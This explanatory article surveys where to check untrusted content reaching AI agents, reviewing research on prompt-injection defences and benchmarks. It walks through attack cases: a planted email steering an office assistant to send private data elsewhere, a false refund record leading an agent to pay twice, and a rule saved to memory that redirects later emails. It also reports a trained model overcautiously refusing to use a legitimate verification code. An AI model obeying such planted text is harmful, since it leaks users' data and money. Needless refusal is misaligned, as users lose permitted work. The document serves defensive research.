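# Where to check untrusted content that reaches an AI agent during a task

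## How outside text reaches an agent during a task

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The tools let it search the web, open files, run commands or handle email. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user or developer, and any of them can write an instruction where there should only be information. If the model follows that instruction, the attacker can use the permissions the user gave the agent. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. They disagree about whether a defence belongs at the incoming text, inside the model, in the way the system divides up its work, or at the agent's actions before they are carried out.

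For example, an AI office assistant might have one tool that reads its user's inbox and another that sends email. The user asks it to read this week's messages about a project meeting and send a summary to a named colleague. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to send private data from the inbox to a different address. The user is honest, nobody has tampered with the model, and both tools work as designed.

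### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps apply to the office assistant. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the system's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. It converts this text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model takes as input, and queries the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer for the user.

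In the inbox task, the model responds to the first query with a request to read the inbox. The harness fetches the messages, including the planted one, and adds them to the prompt below the user's request. On the second query, the model decides what to send and to whom, with all of that text in its prompt.

The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, and it mostly grows during a task. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged. This saves computation, but it also keeps a planted instruction present at every later decision in the task, and in later tasks if the user continues the same conversation. A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. When the context approaches its size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version derived from the conversation so far, so outside text may still influence the agent after its original wording is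 gone.

An injection has no effect until the agent reads it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed an injection in the first, second or third tool result of 20 short tasks and ran them on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs from the first position, 20% from the second and 10% from the third. Most of the decline occurred because the agent often finished before reaching the injection, not because it resisted. When the injection was in the second result, the agent finished 13 of the 20 tasks without reading it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injections, partly because it called fewer tools. Rashidi suggests that cleaning the first tool result alone would have stopped two thirds of the successful attacks. This is weak evidence for cleaning only the first result, since the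 tasks needed only three tool calls and an attacker can plant text in whatever the agent is likely to open later.

### One stream, with labels but no barrier

Databases once had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL, the language most databases use, a programmer can send the command and the user's input separately, and the database then never executes the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and instructions and data are both just tokens. He thinks the flaw may never go away and that designers should plan for a model that outsiders can always confuse.

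Harnesses wrap each piece of text in tags that mark its role (system, user, tool and so on). Developers train models to give these roles different weight, so that a model treats a tool result as information and never as a command. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well a model's internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a classifier on the activations, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. On injected text, the classifier mostly identified the role that the text imitated instead of the role in its tag. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

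There is a formal version of the argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a standard model maps every token to a vector with the same function, whoever wrote it. The word "send" becomes the same vector in the user's request and in the outsider's email. Suppose a detector sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the source is trusted, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

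P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the two never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error of 5%. Only complete separation brings it to zero.

How much this proves depends on which representations are meant. The raw token vectors clearly overlap, because the two sources share a vocabulary. In the deeper layers, where the model chooses a tool call, it has mixed in position, tags and surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that the representations still overlap. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption plausible for the models they tested, but a theorem that depends on it is weaker than the word "impossible" in its abstract suggests. The theorem also concerns only perfect prevention, not how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to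 systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount and then trains the model on the difference. Unlike in a standard model, a word in an email then has a different vector from the same word in a request. The harness has to identify in advance which text is data. An attacker cannot forge the rotation by rewording the text, though the model must still learn to treat rotated tokens as data.

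### Who can write to the context

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. It can enter through six points.

| Entry point | What arrives there | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The task, plus anything the user pastes in | The user, and the author of any pasted text |
| Retrieved document | Web pages, shared files, search results | Anyone who can publish a page or edit the file |
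| Tool result | Emails, calendar entries, database records, command output | Anyone who supplies the underlying records, such as any sender of email |
| Tool description | The name, purpose and inputs of each tool | The publisher of the tool |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier sessions | The agent, and through it the authors of what it read at the time |
| Message from another agent | Requests and answers between agents | The other agent, and through it the authors of what that agent read |

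The rows overlap, since most agents retrieve documents by calling a tool. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), lists the authority that model vendors assign to each channel. The system prompt ranks near the top and the user's message in the middle. Tool results, web pages, automatically saved memory and messages from subordinate agents have no authority, and neither does text that a user quotes in her own message. Tool descriptions written by the developer rank high, but those that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools to agents, rank at the bottom. The ranking summarises several vendors' documents, which differ in places, and it records how models ought to treat the text.

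Messages between agents are easy to overlook because they look internal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives an example in which a coordinating agent calls other agents as if they were tools, for a task about overheating in an industrial chiller. The coordinator asks one agent for a list of the chiller's sensors, then includes the list in a question to another. If the first agent had read a doctored record, text from that record could reach the second agent without an outsider contacting that agent.

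In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed 479 successful attacks on two coding agents that people already use, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacks came in through tool descriptions, tool results, memory, existing files, files the attacker had created, and skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The researchers searched for attacks and kept the ones that worked, so the count shows that a wide range of attacks can succeed but does not give a success rate.

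An attacker may succeed while controlling very little of this text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied a seller who can write only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. An assistant running on GPT-5 recommended products to simulated users. Instructions planted in the product text raised the share of users who approved the seller's product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. The users were language models, so the figures may not carry over to people. The assistant stayed within its permissions throughout and the user made the final choice, so a check that looks only for forbidden actions would not have detected the attack.

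### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data segments, which include retrieved documents, tool results, memory and other agents' replies. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts text into u to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party puts text into d, and a model working for someone else follows it. The email in the inbox is an indirect injection. Both differ from a jailbreak, which aims to get a model past its safety training and doesn't have to override another party's instructions.

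*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that whoever attacked a model was also typing into it. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through the content of a web page. They also named email and stored memory as routes, years before attackers used some of them against commercial products. They noted a case between direct and indirect injection, in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into her own message.

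Apart from that case, the user's message in an indirect attack contains little for a check to detect. The office worker's request for a meeting summary is harmless, and a filter should pass it.

### Immediate, staged and delayed attacks

An injected instruction can take effect as soon as the agent reads it or later in the task, and the delay affects what a check can detect.

In the simplest form of the inbox attack, the assistant reads the planted email and sends the private data in its next action. The email and the action it causes are therefore next to each other in the context.

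A staged attack reaches its goal through several causally linked steps within one task. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that handles refunds. In a clean run, it pays two refunds and flags another order as already refunded. In the attacked run, false information in a tool result leads it to doubt that earlier refund. It confirms that the order, amount and payee match genuine records, then pays out another $3,612.59, three significant steps after the false information arrived. Each step looks like diligent work, and the user receives the report she asked for, complete except for this error, with the payment listed in it.

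A delayed-trigger attack is planted in one session and takes effect in a later one. Leong (2026) describes an example in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. An agent reads a document containing a false rule about where to send copies of email and saves the rule to memory. In a later session, the user asks for a routine status message and the agent obeys the rule. By then the conversation in which it read the document no longer exists. A model can also save such a rule without later acting on it.

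### How researchers score a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. It means little alone, because an agent that refuses every task scores zero, the best possible result. Researchers also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place. For defences that stop individual actions, they may add a false-block rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of actions the defence blocks among those that do not advance an attack. In the inbox task, a false block would stop the legitimate summary from reaching the colleague.

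Attack success and utility are usually measured per task, but the false-block rate is measured per action, so a low false-block rate can still interrupt many tasks. If a defence wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions and its errors are independent, a task with three such actions has a 14% chance of at least one wrongful block, and a task with ten has a 40% chance.

Much of the published evidence comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings with 74 tools between them: an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage (40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals), a Slack messaging team (21 and 5), a travel agency (20 and 7) and a bank (16 and 9). The researchers paired each of the 97 tasks with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection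 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairings.

The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page. After each run, a short program checks the state of the simulated world, for instance whether money has left the account, to determine separately whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report both benign utility, which counts the tasks solved with no attack present, and utility under attack, which counts the cases in which the agent solves the task and the attack has no side effects.

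Low attack success on this benchmark can mean that an agent resists attacks or that it isn't capable enough to carry them out. The stronger models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. A defence can also lower the score by making the agent worse at everything. One detector in the original tests ended the run whenever it flagged a tool result, and its false alarms greatly reduced utility.

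AgentDojo's workspace contains tasks much like the meeting summary, but in its other settings the agent sometimes has to act on details in outside text. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file. The amount and the payee have to come from that file, so an agent that ignored everything in outside text could not do the job. In 17% of the security cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack. The inbox example belongs to this group because the assistant must be able to read and send mail, so removing its other tools would still leave the attacker with the ones the attack requires.

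The benchmark's authors noted that it did not cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in a row without clearing the context. It also has no attacks stored in memory that take effect in a later session, and its tasks contain few outside instructions that the agent should follow. Partly for this last reason, *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer, more open-ended tasks and some helpful third-party instructions. A defence that discards every instruction in outside text would lose utility on AgentDyn.

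### Four places to stop the planted email

One approach is to screen text as it enters, so that the harness either removes the planted email or clearly labels it as data for the model. Another is to train the model to ignore instructions in data, so that it reads the whole inbox and still writes only the summary. A third is to isolate the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, so that it decides on the summary and its recipient without seeing the contents of the emails. The last approach assumes that some injection will eventually get through and limits the agent's actions, so that a check outside the model blocks any message that would send private data to the wrong address.

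## The case for screening and marking text as it enters

An entry check inspects, marks or rewrites text before it enters the agent's context. It is the easiest of the four defences to add to an existing agent because the developer doesn't have to change the model or the agent's design. This matters most to companies that rent a model and cannot retrain it. The check also works with any tool that returns text, whether the text comes from an inbox, a web search or a database.

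The best argument for screening incoming text is that it can stop an attack before the agent reads it. If the harness removes the planted instruction from the inbox, the office assistant never sees it and carries on with the summary. A check on outgoing messages could stop the private data from leaving, but by then the assistant may have dropped the summary. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) measured this loss in *SPILLWAY*, using injections that imitate part of the conversation. Under attack, an agent protected by ROPE, a defence that limits where actions may go, completed 15.7% of its office tasks, even though only 0.2% of the attacks succeeded. With SPILLWAY, which cleans incoming text as well as checking actions, the same model completed 42.1%. The two systems differ in other ways, so cleaning may not account for the whole gap.

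### Checks on the user's message

Developers commonly put their first check on the user's message. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, this is an "input guardrail", a function that reads the message and can stop the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent whose guardrail rejects requests for help with maths homework. The guardrail can call a small, cheap model to keep rejected requests from reaching the expensive one. In one version of the toolkit, the guardrail runs alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may start work before the check finishes unless the developer makes it wait.

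A check on the user's message can catch direct injections, jailbreaks and requests outside the agent's purpose. It can also catch an indirect injection that the user has pasted in. Microsoft's detection service, Prompt Shields, scans the user's message for attempts to override the developer's instructions and for hidden instructions in accompanying documents. It scans tool results only for hidden instructions.

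A check on the user's message cannot catch the planted email, because the check runs before the assistant opens the inbox. In systems with several agents, OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, so later agents get no such check. Developers have to attach separate guardrails to individual tools, and OpenAI advises them to put validation next to any tool that can cause side effects.

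### Extending the check to every input

Guidance for practitioners now treats checking only the user's message as a mistake. *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, calls for checks on every entry point described earlier except tool descriptions. One unchecked input is enough to let an attacker's text reach the model, and AWS says retrieved content is the input developers most often miss. It recommends running an attack detector on all retrieved content, blocking even low-confidence matches, and restricting the agent to approved sources where feasible.

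Such checks take little work to add. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* adds them with one short piece of code that runs before the agent starts and before and after each tool call. The code sends the text to AWS's detection service and acts on the result. The developer doesn't edit the tools or the agent's logic, and can set strict rules for web search and different ones for customer records.

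The sample code joins all the text in a tool result together and replaces the whole result with an error message if the detector flags any of it. If the inbox tool returned the week's messages in one result, a single planted email would keep the assistant from reading any of them. The private data would be safe, but any outsider could prevent the summary by sending an email that triggers the detector.

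### Three ways to mark untrusted text

Spotlighting avoids that loss because it keeps the text and marks it as data. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) described three forms in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The harness transforms the untrusted text, then adds an explanation of the mark to the system prompt, with an instruction not to obey marked text. Here is how the model would receive the sentence "The meeting moved to Tuesday."

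| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | «The meeting moved to Tuesday.» |
| Datamarking | The^meeting^moved^to^Tuesday. |
| Encoding (base64) | VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZWQgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4= |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the untrusted text, so the middle of a long email looks like any other text. Datamarking repeats the mark throughout, in this case by replacing every space with it. Encoding rewrites the whole text in another alphabet, which a capable model can decode as it reads. In an agent, the harness marks each tool result as it arrives. *RAISED* (2026) notes that delimiting needs no further training or second model.

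Hines and colleagues tested these forms on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword, and asked the models to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the proper answer, so a summary that merely mentioned the instruction was a failure.

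A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference to the attack success rate against GPT-3.5, while delimiting cut it by about half, from roughly 60%. Datamarking did much better, cutting the rate in summarisation from about 50% to 3.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 40% to zero for an older model. In question answering, the rates with datamarking were 8.0% for GPT-3.5 and 1.0% for GPT-4. Encoding reduced GPT-3.5's rate to 0.0% in summarisation and 1.8% in question answering.

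Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 could handle encoded text on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. The paper's abstract gives a final attack rate below 2%, but for GPT-3.5, only encoding, which lowered its test scores, achieved that in both tasks.

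They advised against delimiting in practice, since an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggested drawing a new random marker before every call to the model, so that a leaked marker is useless to an attacker by the next call. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *Nᵏ* possible values, so five characters from a set of 30 give 24.3 million. They also suggested inserting the marker at random positions, since fixed positions are predictable.

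These earlier results come from old models in agents without tools, and the attacker's goal, getting the agent to reply with a keyword, was much simpler than getting it to send private data to a stranger. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested spotlighting on AgentDojo with tools and a stronger model, GPT-4o. It lowered attack success only from 57.7% to 41.7%, and it lowered the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 83.0% to 71.7%. However, AgentDojo's built-in spotlighting is the delimiting form, so these results are poor evidence against datamarking or encoding.

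Microsoft, where Hines and colleagues work, announced spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields in 2025. The feature uses base64 encoding and is off by default. Microsoft (2025) describes spotlighting as one preventive layer, followed by detection and then by limits on the damage if an attack succeeds, and does not present it as sufficient on its own.

### Why marking works, and where it should fail

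Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They compared a language model to an early telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Engineers stopped accidental interference by moving the tones to other frequencies, but people who could generate the tones still made free calls. The researchers guessed that marking similarly moves untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations without securing the boundary.

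In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a defence that inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. After varying the settings, they concluded that it works mainly by breaking up tokenisation, and less by labelling the text. An injection's words no longer reach the model as their usual tokens, so the model is less likely to take them as an instruction, but it can still summarise the email.

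If so, spotlighting should work poorly against injections in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word and marks between characters leave it intact. Shi and colleagues inferred this from the mechanism and did not test it. Their explanation also fits the strong results for encoding, which changes every token. But a model that can decode an email well enough to summarise it can presumably recover an instruction from it too.

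Their measurements varied widely between models. They used three automated methods to find injections that would make Gemini reveal a passport number with no defence in place, then tried the same injections against spotlighting. The table gives the range across the most successful injections from each method.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82–98% | 0–3% |
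| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88–99% | 3–33% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 97–100% | 13–75% |

The tests on Gemini 2.0 used a calendar tool instead of email, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The result for Flash is also less impressive than it looks, because against one attack method it returned an empty response 68% of the time with spotlighting, compared with 8% without it. Shi and colleagues did not see a significant rise in empty responses on ordinary emails, so a user would have noticed this mostly during an attack.

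*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also proves a limit on what marking can guarantee. It treats the mark as an injective function, meaning that two different texts never look the same after marking. Any useful mark must have roughly this property, or the model would lose information it needs. But an injective function can always be undone, so for every model that obeys instructions in raw text, there is a possible model that obeys the same instructions in marked text. The proof concerns the worst possible model and does not predict how Gemini or GPT will behave. Still, it qualifies the claim that spotlighting needs no change to the model, because the developer still needs a model that honours the marks.

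### Detectors

A detector reads a tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. The developer sets a threshold and decides what happens when the estimate exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

The simplest detectors measure how improbable a text is as ordinary language. Shi and colleagues set one to flag 1% of harmless emails. It caught about 70% of the injections from an attack method that produces strings of odd tokens, but none of those written in fluent sentences. They also gave the full conversation, including the retrieved email, to ShieldGemma, a separate Google model for moderating harmful content, and asked whether it contained an injection. ShieldGemma identified 96–98% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it also flagged 31% of harmless cases in those tests and 82% in the tests with Flash. The harmless emails were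 spam, which probably resembled the content ShieldGemma had learned to flag. When the researchers asked Gemini itself to judge, false alarms fell to 2% or less, and it still caught nearly every attack in the tests with Pro.

Detectors trained specifically on injections can get nearly perfect test scores. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one, PromptSentinel-X, with 98.5% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The detector's 465 test records came from the same collection as its training data, so the paper warns against comparing that score with results on unfamiliar text.

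Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection and the detector always catches it. For each injection it catches, it will also flag about 50 harmless results, so only about one alarm in 51 is real. If each alarm ends the task or deletes the result, nearly all of the disruption to users will happen when nobody is attacking them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw an extreme case on τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks. A standard detector stopped every attack, but it cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 51.7% to 6.9%.

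A false alarm does less harm when the detector marks suspicious text instead of removing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the coding agent. When it finds something suspicious, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat the content sceptically and return to the user's request. A false alarm then adds only a few words to the context. However, the model still reads the injection and may follow it, which is one reason Anthropic pairs the detector with a separate check on the agent's actions.

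Some evidence suggests that added safeguards help even a well-trained model. Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in browser tests where the attacker could make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These figures describe whole systems, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from screening incoming text.

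Most detectors look for instructions, but an attacker may not need one. In the refund case described earlier, a false record about a past payment led the agent to pay again, and the record contained no command to detect. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes such planted facts as largely invisible to current defences. One of its examples is DataSentinel, which gives a model a known instruction and flags any text that stops the model from following it. A false statement passes if it doesn't interfere with that instruction. *PARSE* (2026) notes that spotlighting gives the model no useful signal when an attack resembles the ordinary content of a document. Planted facts don't always work, however. The forensic paper cites an experiment in which false comments that the code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it.

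### Sanitisers

A sanitiser removes suspected instructions from a tool result and passes on the rest. In the inbox task, it would delete the planted instruction and keep the information about the meeting. This gives the user what they want, provided the sanitiser can tell the two apart.

Paraphrasing, the crudest version, has a second model restate the text in the hope that an injection will not survive the change of wording. Shi and colleagues found that it cut two kinds of attack on Gemini 1.5 to 1% or less but left a third at 36–40%. Restating a clear instruction often produces another clear instruction. *PARSE* points out that paraphrasing also weakens legitimate authoritative language, a serious fault if the document is a contract or a safety procedure. Paraphrasing adds delay too, because the agent must wait for the new text, whereas a detector can run while the agent composes its response.

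Bhagwatkar and colleagues give the rewriting model more context. They place two "firewalls" between the agent and its tools, both language models that follow written instructions. The Minimizer reads the user's request, the tool's description and the inputs the agent proposes to send, and removes from those inputs any confidential information the task does not require. The Sanitizer reads the tool's result alongside the user's request and rewrites the result without the suspected injection, noting what it removed.

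If the office assistant follows the instruction in the planted email, the Minimizer should strip the private data from the outgoing message. The Sanitizer should remove the instruction before the assistant reads it. The Sanitizer does read the instruction and could be fooled by it, but it can only pass on text, not send email.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Minimizer alone cut attack success from 57.7% to 18.2%, and the Sanitizer alone cut it to zero. Using both also cut it to zero, but the agent then completed only 58.4% of its tasks without an attack, because the Minimizer sometimes removed details that a tool needed. The Sanitizer alone was therefore the better defence. The researchers could use only the Sanitizer on Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, because the tools there take no inputs from the agent.

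| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Sanitizer | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence → Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% |
| InjecAgent (basic attacks) | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% → 59.1% |

The paper's abstract describes this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which overstates the result on Agent Security Bench. The researchers report that the Sanitizer never mistook harmless text for an attack, but when they examined nine AgentDojo tasks on which it repeatedly lowered performance, they found two in which it had deleted something the agent needed. They attributed the other seven to mistakes by the agent. On τ-bench, the agent completed more tasks with the Sanitizer than without it when there was nothing to sanitise,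 so the rewriting must have affected the agent's work in some way other than removing attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also recommend that nobody use Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent for future evaluations. On Agent Security Bench, the test harness itself adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also earn full marks for usefulness on this benchmark by calling every available tool. InjecAgent does not measure usefulness.

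They think AgentDojo is worth repairing. Some of its injections overwrite information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it resists the attack. Some of its scoring programs also reject correct work, for instance because the agent sent an extra message. After repairs, an undefended GPT-4o completed 72.2% of its tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

Their most damaging criticism of the benchmarks also applies to their own result. The attacks tend to use fixed phrases and conspicuous formatting that a language model can easily recognise, so an attack success rate of zero may mean only that the Sanitizer recognises that style. Their own stronger attacks, some adapted to the defence, succeeded against it 30% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack setting.

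### Removed text as evidence

SPILLWAY, which Lim and colleagues published in November 2026, sanitises text using fixed rules. It never calls a model, so attackers cannot override it with instructions in the text, and it adds almost no delay. The rules remove text that imitates a turn in the conversation, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account details have changed. The last rule covers one kind of false claim that an instruction detector might miss.

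The system keeps the text its sanitiser removes. Before the agent sends anything, a separate check refuses recipients and accounts that appear neither in the user's request nor in a trustworthy field, such as the sender line of an email. This check also blocks some legitimate actions, so a small model can review a refusal and reverse it, unless the recipient or account appears in the removed text. When a user asked an agent to pay a bill without the sanitiser running, the reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. With the sanitiser running, that account number was in the removed text, so the refusal stood without review.

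Lim and colleagues compared SPILLWAY with AgentDojo's spotlighting and a standard detector, and averaged the results over three small models and four settings. An attack counted as successful if an action reached a recipient the user had never named.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
| Spotlighting | 28.3% | 52.8% | 40.3% |
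| Detector | 6.0% | 33.2% | 23.0% |
| SPILLWAY | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.4% |

When Lim and colleagues tested the parts separately on one model, the check on recipients stopped every attack without the sanitiser, so the zero result is not evidence for screening. Adding the sanitiser did raise the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points in both the Slack and travel settings, because an agent that never reads the injection does not propose actions that the check will refuse. Results also varied widely around the averages. For GPT-4o-mini in the office workspace, SPILLWAY as a whole raised task completion under attack from 39.8% to 86.3%, but for the smallest model in the Slack setting, it lowered completion from 41.9% to 28.6%.

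Fixed rules recognise only what their writers anticipated, and one of SPILLWAY's rules matches the template for AgentDojo's standard attack. The sanitiser's benefit in those tests therefore partly reflects prior knowledge of the attack. Lim and colleagues also ran the whole system on two sets of banking attacks, each with 144 cases, that they had not used in writing the rules. The attacks succeeded in 1.4% of cases in one set and none in the other. The check on recipients was also running, so these results don't show how often the sanitiser alone would recognise an unfamiliar injection.

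## The case for training the model to disregard instructions in data

The argument for training is that the model doing a task has more context than any outside check, so it should learn which text to follow as instructions and which to use only as information. In AgentDojo's banking task, for example, an agent paying a bill has to take the amount and the payee from a file while ignoring any instruction in that file to pay someone else. A filter has only the file, and a check on payments has little more than the payee and the amount. The model has the user's request, its own plan and everything it has read so far.

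Ordinary safety training does not teach a model to disregard instructions in data. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never produces offensive content could still follow a planted instruction, because the instruction looks legitimate. Forwarding an email, for example, is a normal task for an office assistant. They also found, as AgentDojo did, that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack.

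### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

Developers teach the ranking with two kinds of examples. In some, the lower-ranked text is compatible with the rest. For example, the developer sets up an email assistant, the user asks for a summary in Spanish, and the correct response is a Spanish summary. In others, the texts conflict. For example, an email in the inbox asks the assistant to send private data elsewhere, and the correct response is the one the model would have given without that request. A model trained only on conflicts could do well by ignoring everything below the developer's instructions, which would make it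 useless.

### StruQ and SecAlign

A model can apply the ranking only if it can tell where each piece of text came from. StruQ ("structured queries"), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, handles this partly outside the model. The harness puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them.

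The developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples. Each example has an instruction, some data and a correct answer. In some examples, the data contains a second instruction, but the correct answer responds only to the first. For the office assistant, the input would be the request for a meeting summary and an inbox with a planted instruction, and the correct answer would be the summary.

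SecAlign, a later method from the same group, adds a wrong answer to each example. The model learns to prefer the summary, y⁺, over a response that obeys the planted instruction, y⁻. It does this through direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts to differences. The loss falls when the summary gains probability relative to the obedient response. The formula compares the two answers on attacked inputs and does not directly limit how the model's behaviour changes on harmless ones.

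### Training against automated attackers

A model trained on a fixed set of injections may learn to recognise only those, so Google and OpenAI use automated attackers to find new ones.

Shi and colleagues built theirs around an email scenario much like the planted message in the inbox. The attacker wants Gemini to send private information to an outsider, but does not know what that information is. It therefore tests each candidate injection on a set of invented conversations and secrets, and looks for the one that succeeds most often. In the harder version of the problem, the attacker sees only Gemini's output. In the easier version, it also has an estimate of how close Gemini came to complying, so it can learn from failed attempts.

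Google used what it learned from attacking Gemini 2.0 to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples. According to Shi and colleagues, this training can make a model harder to attack with no noticeable loss on other tasks, although earlier research often found one. They also say it is clearly not enough alone. Training improves resistance to known attacks, and nobody can list all the possible ones.

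OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is a language model that sends an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. In a test of indirect injections against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI then began using GPT-Red to train its commercial models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the first commercial model trained this way, failed one sixth as often on a test of direct injections as GPT-5.5, which was four months older.

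### RAISED and the overcautious model

Training a model to distrust tool results can make it too cautious. *RAISED*, published in October 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password on its own. The service sends a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model retrieves the code and finishes the job, but a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for it. Its training penalised following directions in tool results and included few examples where following them was correct.

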